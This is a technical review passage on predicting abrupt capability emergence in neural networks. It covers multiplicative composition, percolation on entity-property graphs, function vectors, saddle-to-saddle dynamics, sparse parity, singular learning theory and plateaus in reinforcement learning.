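Most tasks require more than attending to the right word. Writing an angry letter in the past tense, for example, requires control of both tone and tense. A combined skill like this may appear abruptly even though each part improves gradually. When it appears may still be predictable, if it regularly follows its parts.

### Small blue triangles

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), which shares authors with the later circle experiment, studied combined skills in image generators. The images varied in shape, colour and size, with two values each, giving eight classes. The model trained on large red circles and on the three classes that differ from them in one property. The hardest test was the small blue triangle, which differs from even the nearest training classes in two properties.

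The model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes by about the fourth pass through the data, but it made most things red until about the tenth. Around the 20th pass, it could use blue in new combinations that differed from its training data by one property. It suddenly began drawing small blue triangles around the 40th pass.

Okawa and colleagues scored each image with three classifiers and multiplied the results:

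score = P(shape right) · P(colour right) · P(size right)

They propose that this multiplication explains the sudden rise, because one low probability keeps the whole product low. When they averaged the three probabilities instead, progress looked smooth.

They illustrate the idea with a simple calculation. Suppose a task needs n independent skills, and at every step the model has a probability p of acquiring each one it still lacks. The probability that it has all of them after t steps is

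P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

The table shows when P passes three levels if p is 0.001.

| Skills needed | P reaches 10% | P reaches 50% | P reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 110 | step 690 | step 2,300 |
| 10 | step 1,600 | step 2,700 | step 4,600 |
| 100 | step 3,800 | step 5,000 | step 6,900 |

Requiring more skills makes the wait longer but doesn't make the rise faster. The rise takes about 3,000 steps for both 10 and 100 skills, and looks sharper for 100 only because a longer flat stretch comes first. The calculation also doesn't derive a jump from gradual learning, because in it each skill switches on in a single step. The combined skill therefore also switches on in a single step in any one run, and the smooth curve is an average over many runs.

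### When the steepness is real

The steep rise is real for anyone who wants small blue triangles, because the share of usable images rises as steeply as the score. As with exact match, though, it isn't evidence that anything changed quickly inside the model. The score is a product, so its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of its parts. If multiplication is the only cause of the steepness, the logarithm of the score changes no more abruptly than the logarithms of the parts.

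Comparing the combined skill with its parts at the same checkpoint is more informative. Suppose a model gets shape, colour and size each right 90% of the time on familiar combinations. If errors are independent, it should get all three right on a new combination about 73% of the time. A score near 73% means the model needed nothing beyond the parts. But if the score rises from 5% at one checkpoint to 70% a few hundred steps later, while the parts stay at 90%, the model has learned to combine them, and the rise would still appear under a different scoring rule.

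Okawa and colleagues' results point partly to such a change. The model got shape and size right early, so the product was close to the colour score and rose late mostly because that score did. The model could also use blue in some new combinations about 20 passes before it could draw small blue triangles. Control over colour therefore seems to have spread from familiar cases to more distant ones. If drawing in blue were a single independent skill, as in the calculation above, it would have become available in every combination at once.

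Multiplication can also happen inside the network. An induction head's attention depends on the strength of the marks multiplied by the strength of the matching, and changing how the output is scored cannot remove that multiplication.

### Paths between entities and properties

Some skills depend on thousands of separate facts instead of a few abilities. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for these skills. Suppose the training text describes a man as tall, a lawyer as tall and a man as stoic, but never a lawyer as stoic. A model could still work out that "the lawyer is stoic" is an acceptable sentence, because both men and lawyers are described as tall.

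A bipartite graph, a network whose edges run only between two groups, formalises this. Here the groups are entities and properties, and an edge connects every entity and property that occur together in training. "Lawyer" and "stoic" have no edge between them, but a path connects them through "tall" and "man". Lubana and colleagues propose that the model can judge an unseen pair once such a path exists.

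Percolation theory describes when scattered edges join up into one large cluster. Suppose there are E entities and K properties, and each possible pair has an edge with probability p. Follow an edge from an entity to a property. That property leads to about p·E other entities, and each of those leads to about p·K other properties. Each round trip therefore multiplies the number of properties reached by about p²·E·K. If this factor is below 1, the trail soon dies out, and if it is above 1, the trail can keep growing. The threshold is where the factor equals 1:

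p = 1/√(E·K), or √(E·K) edges in total.

With 1,000 entities and 4,000 properties, there are 4,000,000 possible pairs, so the threshold is about 2,000 edges, or 0.05% of all pairs. The next table gives the size of the largest cluster in a random graph with these proportions, calculated in the limit of a very large graph.

| Edges | Share of pairs seen | Entities in the cluster | Properties in the cluster | Pairs joined through the cluster |
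|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.025% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 2,200 | 0.055% | 23% | 12% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.075% | 71% | 41% | 29% |
| 4,000 | 0.1% | 91% | 60% | 54% |

At twice the threshold, the model has been trained on one pair in a thousand, but paths connect more than half of all pairs. The cluster's share grows continuously from zero, with a kink at the threshold, so the transition is second-order.

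The number of edges rises steadily as the model sees more text, so it could serve as an early warning. Researchers could even count the edges in the training data before training begins. But the graph describes what a model could infer, not whether it will learn to do so through gradient descent. The theory also treats a path of any length as usable, though a chain of twenty links would probably be harder for a real network to use than a chain of three.

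### A language with 18,000 properties

Lubana and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. Every property in a class suits every entity in that class, but the training sentences pair each entity with only 15% of them. A two-layer transformer saw 128 new sentences at every step. Its tasks were to write sentences, to put scrambled sentences in order, and to write sentences containing given words. It learned in three phases:

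1. **Grammar.** Within about 100 steps, the model started to write grammatical sentences.
2. **Verbs.** Around step 1,000, just as its grammar peaked, the model went from almost never to almost always choosing verbs that suited their subjects and objects. The loss dropped, and soon afterwards the model also got better at unscrambling and at using given words. It still chose suitable descriptive properties only slightly more than 10% of the time, which is chance level with ten classes.
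3. **Descriptive properties.** After roughly 10,000 steps, accuracy on these properties began to climb, and it eventually reached 30–35%. By Lubana and colleagues' formula, a model that had merely memorised every pair in its training data would reach 25%, so this model had learned to judge some unseen pairs.

Lubana and colleagues call an ability emergent only if several tasks improve suddenly and together when the model learns some general regularity in the data. The second phase fits this definition well. The third phase, which percolation should explain, is a much weaker example. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain took longer. That looks more like the kink that percolation theory describes than like a jump.

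The main test of the theory is when the third phase starts. If it starts when the graph reaches its threshold, the starting step should grow with the square root of the number of properties. Lubana and colleagues varied that number from 14,800 to 38,800, which should delay the start by a factor of 1.6. When they divided the training steps by the square root of the number of properties, the bends in the accuracy curves for sentence writing lined up. More properties did not delay the learning of grammar or verbs, which suggests that the model learned these separately.

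For unscrambling, the best exponent was 1.5 instead of 0.5, which means a delay by a factor of about 4. Lubana and colleagues don't explain this. An earlier version of the paper, *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), shows that the exponent also depends on the measure. On unscrambling, two measures based on the rank of the correct property gave 0.5, while log-likelihood gave 2. Some comparisons also rescaled the vertical axis, which makes curves easier to line up. The evidence for an exponent of 0.5 is therefore decent for one task but mixed overall.

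The theory predicts how the starting step scales, but not its actual value. For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the threshold is about 4,000 pairs. About a quarter of the sentences describe a property, so the model sees about 32 pairs per step and passes the threshold near step 130, long before the third phase begins. If only a small, random fraction of exposures had a lasting effect, the starting step would be later but would still grow as K^0.5. If the model instead needs to see each pair r times, the starting step should grow roughly as K^(1 − 1/(2r)), or K^0.75 for two exposures. The experiment does not establish which of these happens.

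Lubana and colleagues distinguish their result from grokking because sentences hardly ever repeat during training. The distinction is less clear for pairs of entities and properties, which do repeat. Lubana and colleagues themselves describe the start of the third phase as a change from memorising pairs to generalising.

### Function vectors

To predict when a language model will learn a combined task, it would help to know which tasks it performs in similar ways. Function vectors offer one way to compare them. A function vector is an activation vector that makes a model perform a particular task when researchers add it to the residual stream. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, construct one from prompts that show a task by example, such as pairs of opposites followed by a new word:

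1. They average each attention head's output at the last token over many such prompts.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task. They then replace one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. They choose the heads with the largest effect across tasks and add up those heads' average outputs for one task:

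v(task) = Σ (average output of head j on that task), summed over the chosen heads.

Todd and colleagues built the function vector for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, from 10 of its 448 attention heads. Without examples in the prompt, the model averaged 5.5% accuracy on six tasks, including giving opposites and turning present-tense verbs into the past tense. Adding the function vector raised this to 57.5%. They counted only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so the vector triggers an ability the model already has.

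A function vector represents an operation rather than a concept such as anger. Adding an anger direction pushes any text the same way, but the vector for opposites has to turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot". Todd and colleagues also had partial success combining some tasks by adding and subtracting their vectors. However, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to make Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples.

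### The order in which models learn tasks

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested their implicit curriculum hypothesis, which holds that skills appear in a similar order across language models, with combined skills after their parts. They used 91 tasks, 53 simple and 38 composite. The simple tasks included copying, forming plurals, translating words and arithmetic. The composite tasks chained simple operations, for example turning "run" into "RUNNING", or "hola" into "olleh" by translating it and reversing the letters.

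The researchers tested ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. They used about 20 checkpoints per model, none from later than the first trillion training tokens. They defined a task's emergence time as the first checkpoint where the model got at least 80% of the answers exactly right. Copying came early, followed by changes of case and word form, then translation, and finally harder or composite tasks. For each pair of models, they computed a rank correlation, which is 1 if both models learn the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

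This agreement is impressive for models trained on different data, but it depends on how emergence is defined. When Liu and colleagues instead defined it as reaching 80% of a model's own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and for one pair it was only 0.08. They argue, reasonably, that a relative threshold is misleading because a weak model can reach it without being able to do the task. But a fixed threshold also mixes timing with difficulty. All the tasks a model never learned were tied for last place, so two models that failed the same tasks seemed to agree about order.

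In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it emerged before one part, and in 3 before both. Some of this ordering follows from multiplying the accuracies of the parts. If a model gets each of two operations right 85% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the combination right only 72% of the time, still below the threshold. A composite can therefore emerge late even if the model has nothing more to learn about combining the parts.

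All three cases in which the composite skill came first involved finding a first letter. The example for the simple version asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composite versions use single words, so the supposedly simple version may have been harder.

### Filling in a missing learning curve

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a composite task changed during training, using other tasks with similar function vectors. For some models, they used average residual-stream activations because these worked better than the outputs of selected heads. They measured the similarity between tasks i and j as

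K(i, j) = exp(−‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² / (2σ²))

where σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The predicted accuracy at step t is then

â(t) = k · (K + λI)⁻¹ · y(t)

Here y(t) lists the model's accuracy on the other tasks at that step, k lists their similarity to the missing task, I is the identity matrix and λ limits overfitting. The prediction is a weighted combination of the other learning curves.

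Across models, the average R² for 26 composite tasks ranged from about 0.68 to 0.84, out of a maximum of 1. But R² here is a squared correlation, so a predicted curve with the right shape can score well even if its values are too high or too low. For the smallest model, R² was 0.68, but predictions were off by an average of 19.5 percentage points. For most of the other models, the error was 7 to 14 points.

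When the researchers used only the simple tasks to make predictions, the error grew in every model, by 13.5 points on average. The curves for composite tasks therefore shared something that the curves for simple tasks did not capture. The models may have had to learn how to combine operations, but composite scores could also be lower just because errors in the parts multiply.

To make these predictions, Liu and colleagues needed prompts that the model already answered correctly, from which they computed a task's function vector, and the model's accuracy on other tasks at the same step. The method can reconstruct a learning curve that nobody measured, but a developer at step 50,000 can't use it to forecast what a model will be able to do at step 100,000.

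### Sharp and still predictable

An abrupt change can still be predictable. Water boils abruptly, but we can look up the boiling point if we know the pressure. Likewise, in the percolation model, researchers can use the number of entities and properties to calculate when a large cluster will start to form. A stable order of skills would allow a weaker prediction. If a model can translate words and change their case, a developer could expect it to combine the two soon, but would not know whether that will take one more checkpoint or ten.

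Liu and colleagues say they set out to measure the order in which skills appear, not how sharply. Their checkpoints are typically tens of billions of tokens apart, several times the width of the window in which induction heads formed. A threshold also gives the same emergence time to a task whose accuracy rises from 79% to 81% between two checkpoints as to one whose accuracy jumps from zero to 90%. To measure sharpness, researchers would need closely spaced checkpoints between when a model masters the parts and when it masters the combination. At each checkpoint, they could compare the model's accuracy on the combination with the product of its accuracies on the parts.

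## Plateaus and fast drops in the mathematics of training

A combined score can rise steeply when it is the product of several skills, and something similar happens inside any network with more than one layer. The layers' weights multiply each other, which is enough to produce a long plateau and then a fast rise, even when the network learns a single concept. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved a simple version of this problem exactly in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

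### A jump from a smooth equation

They studied deep linear networks, which stack several layers without nonlinear functions between them. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix can, but it learns differently.

Take one concept, and let s be how strongly it links inputs to outputs in the training data. The first layer passes the concept on with weight w₁ and the second with weight w₂, so the network as a whole responds to it with strength a = w₁w₂. The error is ½(s − a)², and gradient descent changes the weights according to

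τ · dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂)

τ · dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so while both are tiny, neither grows much. If they start out equal they stay equal, and the two equations combine into

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

Solving this gives the time needed to get from a starting value a₀ to a value a:

t = (τ/2s) · ln[ a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a)) ]

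Setting a = s/2 gives the midpoint of the rise, (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1). The time from 10% to 90% of s is (τ/2s) · ln 81, which doesn't depend on the starting value. With s = τ = 1:

| Starting value a₀ | Midpoint of the rise | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.000001 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 10⁻¹² | 13.8 | 2.2 |

A smaller starting value lengthens the plateau but does not change the rise. The rise therefore looks more sudden on a plot of the whole run, although the same smooth equation applies throughout. A one-layer network would instead follow da/dt = (s − a)/τ and would have no plateau, like the single-layer network in the swing-by theory.

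Gning and Dohmatob derived the same equation for grokking without weight decay, and Yang and colleagues derived it for the circle task. Here too the logarithm climbs steadily during the plateau, but the error barely changes. When a has grown from a millionth to a hundredth of s, two-thirds of the time to the midpoint has passed, and the error has fallen by 2%.

### Saddle points and stages

At w₁ = w₂ = 0, the error has no slope in any direction, but it isn't at a minimum. The error falls if the two weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs, which makes this point a saddle. Close to a saddle, the slope is roughly proportional to the distance from it, so a network that starts nearby takes a long time to move away.

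Real data contain many concepts. Saxe and colleagues separated them with the singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a matrix into independent pairs of patterns. They applied it to the correlations between inputs and outputs, so that each pair links one input pattern to one output pattern and has its own strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the weights start out suitably aligned, every pair follows the equation above independently of the others. For three concepts that all start at 0.000001, with τ = 1, this gives:

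| Strength s | Reaches 10% | Reaches 90% | Share of the initial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 93.8% |
| 1 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 5.9% |
| 0.25 | 20.5 | 29.3 | 0.4% |

The network learns the concepts in stages. Between times 2.2 and 5.8, the error is almost flat because the network is near a second saddle, where it has learned only the strongest of the three concepts. Theorists use the term "saddle-to-saddle dynamics" for this movement from one saddle to the next. Each concept can be either learned or absent, so there are eight kinds of point where learning could stop. Seven are saddles, and the one where all three concepts are learned is a minimum. The weakest concept accounts for so little of the error that learning it would be practically invisible in the total loss.

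*Neural networks* (2023), a review, describes how deep linear networks also learn broad distinctions before finer ones, as children do. A network might separate animals from plants, for example, long before it separates birds from fish.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network on 32 items arranged in a family tree. Its learning curves stayed close to the exact solution, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the problem. When they started from random weights, the concepts competed and learning took somewhat longer than the formula predicts. Concepts in text are correlated, which breaks another assumption. According to Barez and colleagues, attention heads may specialise through similar dynamics, but researchers have not fully established the connection in realistic transformers.

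### Sparse parity

In the deep linear network, the gradient points in the right direction from the start but is small. In a task called sparse parity, it is also hard to distinguish from noise. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) gave networks n random bits, each +1 or −1. The networks had to learn which k of those bits multiply to give the correct answer. With 50 bits and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of bits. Each output bit in Baherwani and colleagues' 16-bit task posed the same kind of problem. In both tasks, a partly correct set predicts the answer no better than guessing.

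It would be natural to suppose that training wanders at random until it stumbles on the right set. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on problems with up to 30 bits and k up to 4, and every kind could solve them within 100,000 steps, though not on every attempt. Several observations count against random wandering:

- A random search sometimes gets lucky at once, but in a million training runs none finished much earlier than usual.
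- Runs that shared their initial weights but saw different examples took similar times to finish.
- Wider networks, which would have more chances to find the right set at random, stopped getting faster beyond a certain width.

The gradient does in fact contain a weak signal from the first step. Barak and colleagues show this for a single neuron that adds up all n bits and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Averaged over all possible inputs, the gradient is larger for the relevant bits than for the others. Working out their formula for 51 bits gives the following sizes:

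| Relevant bits | Gradient for a relevant bit | Gradient for any other bit | Examples needed for the noise to shrink to the size of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | about 160 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | about 380,000 |

The noise comes from individual examples, each of which contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the gradient. With small batches, the noise hides the signal in any one step. Over many steps, however, the random contributions largely cancel while the small, consistent ones add up, so the relevant weights slowly outgrow the others.

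The loss stays flat in the meantime because the network's answers are still close to guesses. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training to reveal the progress. This measure grew during the plateau, and it looked different when they trained the network on noise. Unlike Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss, it doesn't require knowledge of the final solution, so it is more practical as a warning sign, although it doesn't indicate what the network is about to learn.

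The proof covers fewer cases than the experiments. For ordinary two-layer networks, it requires an even number of relevant bits, special starting weights, and batches so large that the relevant bits stand out after one step. In the experiments, some networks learned from one example per step. Wide networks that raised each neuron's input to the k-th power had no plateau, and their error fell steadily from the beginning.

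Most of these runs, like Gopalani and Hu's experiments, used new examples at every step, so training and test loss fell together. When Barak and colleagues reused a small fixed set of examples and applied weight decay, the networks first fitted that set and generalised much later. The same task can therefore produce either abrupt learning or grokking, depending on how much data the network gets.

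Saddles help explain how sudden jumps and grokking are related. In Gning and Dohmatob's classifier, the slow growth starts near a saddle where the training loss is already low, so escaping it looks like grokking. A parity network that trains on new examples still performs at chance during its plateau, so its slow progress shows up later as a drop in both training and test loss. This account doesn't cover every case of grokking, since in some networks for modular addition the delay depends on how fast weight decay shrinks the weights.

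### Free energy and the amount of data

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from a different question. It concerns which solutions the data favour, regardless of how an optimiser might find them. It treats learning as Bayesian inference, in which every possible setting of the weights has a probability that depends on how well it fits the data. A group of similar solutions has a total probability proportional to exp(−F), where F is its free energy:

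F ≈ nL + λ · ln n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss of the best solution in the group, and λ is its local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights have to be set. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the best, V shrinks roughly as ε^λ. With λ = 10, halving ε shrinks the volume about a thousandfold. A simple solution has a low λ because many slightly different settings of the weights work almost equally well.

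Suppose a complex solution has a loss that is lower by ΔL and a coefficient that is higher by Δλ. It becomes the more probable one when

n · ΔL > Δλ · ln n

With ΔL = 0.01 and Δλ = 20, the two sides compare as follows:

| Examples n | Gain in accuracy, n · ΔL | Cost of complexity, Δλ · ln n | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | Simple |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | Neither |
| 40,000 | 400 | 212 | Complex |

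Both sides change smoothly, but the probability depends on the exponential of their difference, so the complex solution's share rises from 10% to 90% within about 490 examples around the switch. This resembles what physicists call a first-order transition, with the amount of data as the control parameter.

A similar trade-off follows from data compression. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a learner should adopt a more complex feature only when it shortens the description of the data by more than the length of the feature's own description. When the researchers gave neural networks more data on a partly artificial benchmark, the networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

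*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of the free-energy formula. It studies a very small network that compresses six features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each feature gets a direction in a plane, and in good solutions these directions form a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five features and ignores one, with λ = 7 and a loss of 0.069. A hexagon represents all six, with λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at around 600 examples. In samples from the Bayesian distribution, the switch came between 600 and 700.

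### Why the Bayesian switch need not happen in training

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, networks did not make the same switch during ordinary training. Those that reached a pentagon stayed there or moved to a slightly better variant, and the researchers state that the two kinds of transition are not necessarily related.

Bayesian inference compares all solutions, however far apart they are. Gradient descent moves step by step from the current weights, and it may never cross a region of high loss between a good solution and a better one. It may therefore be unable to reach the hexagon even when the hexagon is the most probable solution.

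The number of examples, n, also differs from the number of training steps. Chen and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, yet the loss still fell in stages. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) makes the same point about grokking. In language-model pretraining, n grows with every step, but an optimiser may still take a long time to reach the solutions that the data favour.

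Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link, in which every transition seen in training corresponds to a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions, but not every Bayesian transition has a counterpart in training. They base this on training runs that paused at the same kinds of polygon that matter in the Bayesian analysis, and in which the estimated λ rose whenever the loss dropped. Their calculations were consistent with the proposal for most of the transitions they observed and inconclusive for two.

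### Tests on transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated λ throughout the training of a small language model with two attention layers and about 3 million weights. They divided the run into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the model within each stage.

| Training steps | What the model learned |
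|---|---|
| 0–900 | To predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | To use word positions and common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | To attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | To continue repeated sequences, using induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that would later form the induction mechanism began to write to and read from the same part of the residual stream, though neither the attention patterns nor the outputs showed this yet. So at least some hidden build-up precedes induction heads, the standard example of a mechanism that language models learn abruptly. The stages themselves are not sudden, since the one in which induction heads form takes as many steps as all the earlier stages combined.

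The match between stages and skills is suggestive. Similar stages appeared with other seeds, but the researchers examined so many measures that they were likely to find something changing in most stages. They write in the title that degeneracy (a low λ) "drives" development, but in the discussion they leave a causal connection to future work. The estimate of λ is also less reliable midway through training because λ is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss.

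Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, λ fell while the model improved, which doesn't fit the usual accounts. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, a network becomes more complex at every stage, and the switches that Chen and colleagues studied also raise λ. The theory allows a fall, since a lower λ at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem.

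*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) applies Bayesian reasoning to a transformer's predictions instead of its weights. It models them as a mixture of a memorising strategy and a generalising one:

prediction = P(memorise) · M(s) + P(generalise) · G(s)

where M(s) and G(s) are the two strategies' predictions for a sequence s. The two probabilities depend on a free-energy-like quantity through an S-shaped function. A smooth change in that quantity can therefore switch the model from one strategy to the other quickly, with a mixture in between.

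*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports a different kind of fast change in a larger model, Pythia-1.4B. The paper compares summary measures of the model's activations at 19 checkpoints. Two of the measures jumped between steps 256 and 512, while a third changed without a jump. No public checkpoint falls between those steps, so the jump could have taken ten steps or 250. Measurements on a single model also can't show whether the change gets sharper with model size.

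### From position to meaning

An attention head can select words by position or by meaning. Controlling a concept such as anger presumably requires selecting by meaning. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) calculated how much data an attention layer needs before the semantic solution becomes better than the positional one.

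Their layer reads sentences of two tokens, each a list of d random numbers, and has to imitate a target with the attention pattern

(1 − ω) · (pattern based on meaning) + ω · (fixed pattern based on position)

The number ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much position matters. The researchers found two minima of the training loss. In the positional one, the layer's weights line up with the code for token positions and have no overlap with the target's semantic weights. In the semantic one, this is reversed. As α = n/d, the number of training examples per dimension, rises past a critical value, the solution with the lower loss switches from the positional one to the semantic one. This critical value increases with ω.

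Cui and colleagues measured the benefit of the semantic solution by comparing the attention layer with a simpler layer that can only use positions. In the example they plot, when the attention layer relied on positions, it did worse than the simpler layer. It did better only when α was at or above the critical value.

The calculation describes the minima, not the path of training. Gradient descent reached the predicted solutions when it started close to them, which for the semantic solution meant starting from the correct answer. From random starting weights, it sometimes found one of the two solutions and sometimes got stuck in a third. So a model could keep using positions even with plenty of data. Like Lavie and colleagues' theory of attention, the calculation doesn't predict the training step at which a model would switch.

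### Steep curves and true discontinuities

Every equation above gives a smooth curve for a network of fixed size with fixed starting weights. Some of these curves become discontinuous when a quantity grows or shrinks without limit, if we measure the width of the rise relative to how long it takes to arrive.

For the deep linear network, that relative width is ln 81 / ln(s/a₀ − 1). It is 64% for a starting value of 0.001, 32% for 0.000001 and 16% for 10⁻¹². The width shrinks to zero as the starting weights do, but halving it requires roughly squaring the starting value. With realistic starting weights, the theory predicts only a steep curve.

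Sparse parity has a much stronger limit in an idealised network. Barak and colleagues divided the bits into k groups with one relevant bit each, and had the network multiply k sums, one per group. All weights start at 1. On average the irrelevant weights don't change, and each relevant weight w grows according to

dw/dt = w^(k−1)

With k = 3, this is faster than exponential growth. The network can barely beat guessing until w is comparable to the combined noise from the other bits in its group. It spends about 72% of its training time with an error above 49% when each group has 100 bits, and about 97% when each group has 10,000. Barak and colleagues prove that this share approaches 100% as the groups grow. The relevant weights grow smoothly throughout, so even a true discontinuity in the error can follow a gradual build-up inside the network.

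| Account | What changes | What has to happen for a true discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Deep linear network | Training time | Starting weights shrink to zero |
| Sparse parity, idealised network | Training time | The number of bits grows without limit |
| Singular learning theory | Number of examples | The gap in complexity between solutions grows without limit |
| Solvable attention layer | Examples per dimension | Examples and dimensions grow together without limit |

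In the percolation model, by contrast, even an infinite graph produces only a kink.

A discontinuity can also arise in the training equations themselves. *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data* (2026) analyses a model that uses softmax weights, as attention does, to find one informative item among many random ones. In a simplified calculation where the informative item has a score of z and M others score zero, the informative item receives half the weight when z = ln M. Its weight rises from 10% to 90% as z increases by ln 81, or about 4.4, however large M is. Since ln M grows with M, this interval shrinks relative to the score needed, and the rise approaches a jump.

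In the full model, the informative item receives all the weight on one side of such a boundary, while on the other side the model behaves as if it were averaging over ordinary random items. The training equations are smooth on each side but change form at the boundary, so a network whose weights move continuously can start learning at a different speed the moment it crosses. This instant change is possible only in the limit of an infinitely large problem.

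## Jumps during reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the text always supplies the right next token, so the model gets a useful correction even when it gave that token a tiny probability. In reinforcement learning (RL), which developers usually apply after pretraining, the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model has no success to learn from. Once a few attempts succeed, training makes similar answers more common, and these produce further successes. This feedback alone can cause a long plateau followed by a fast rise in the success rate.

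### How the first successes create the signal

Most of the studies below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets a reward r of 1 or 0. Its advantage is

A = (r − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If all 16 attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. If one succeeds, it has an advantage of 3.9 and each failure has an advantage of −0.26.

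If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^16. The last column of the table assumes 48 equally hard problems per training step.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 16 attempts | Problems with a success, per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 15% | 7 |
| 5% | 56% | 27 |

A small calculation shows how this affects the learning curve. Suppose a single adjustable number x sets the success rate, p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Training on the right answer, as in pretraining, and training on rewarded attempts then give

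dx/dt = 1 − p (right answer supplied)

dx/dt = p(1 − p) (rewarded attempts)

The extra factor of p in the second equation is the chance that the model produces a success to learn from. If p starts at 0.1%, it reaches 50% after 8 units of time under the first equation and after about 1,010 under the second. Under the second equation, p takes 1,000 units to reach 10% and only 27 more to reach 90%. GRPO's rescaling changes these numbers, but its average update is still proportional to p while successes are rare.

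### An invented programming language

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported a curve of this shape in *RL Grokking Recipe*. Their DELTA benchmark includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers turned the game into a small programming language with a new syntax, so that models could not have seen solutions in pretraining. One kind of instruction removes the first colour on the tape and branches on it, and the other adds a colour at the end. In the main set of puzzles, the program must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue.

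Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion weights, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. If that covers all 100 test puzzles, it amounts to 12,800 failures, which is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.02%. Sun and colleagues then trained the model on 742 other puzzles, with 16 attempts per puzzle, and compared three rewards:

- **Full solutions only.** With a reward only for programs that passed every test case, the model made no progress.
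- **Partial credit.** With a reward equal to the share of test cases passed, the reward rose but levelled off after about 100 steps. Fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test.
- **Partial credit, then full solutions.** After a warm-up with partial credit, the researchers switched to the strict reward. The share of full solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed to nearly 100%.

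Reinserting earlier successful programs into later groups of attempts also made the rise happen sooner, though the model then converged more slowly. Showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue had the same effect, but made training less stable. Practice on easier puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only if the intermediate puzzles also involved matching patterns. Equally hard puzzles about comparing numbers did not help. On a harder set of puzzles, even partial credit never led to a full solution.

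The warm-up makes it harder to tell when the model acquired the skill. It probably raised the success rate from near zero to a level where the model could learn from the strict reward, so the model may have learned much of the method before the jump. The strict reward also hides partial progress, because a program that fails one test scores the same as one that fails them all. Plotting the logarithm of the success rate over those 450 steps would show whether it climbed steadily.

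Sun and colleagues studied transfer on a different task, in which a model writes programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model could already solve some of the basic problems, so it needed no warm-up. Its success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. Afterwards it solved 50–75% of slightly harder problems but under 10% of the hard ones. It solved 60–70% of problems that combined two separately trained features, such as gravity and a moving box, compared with almost none before training. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems with qualitatively new behaviour, such as perfectly periodic paths.

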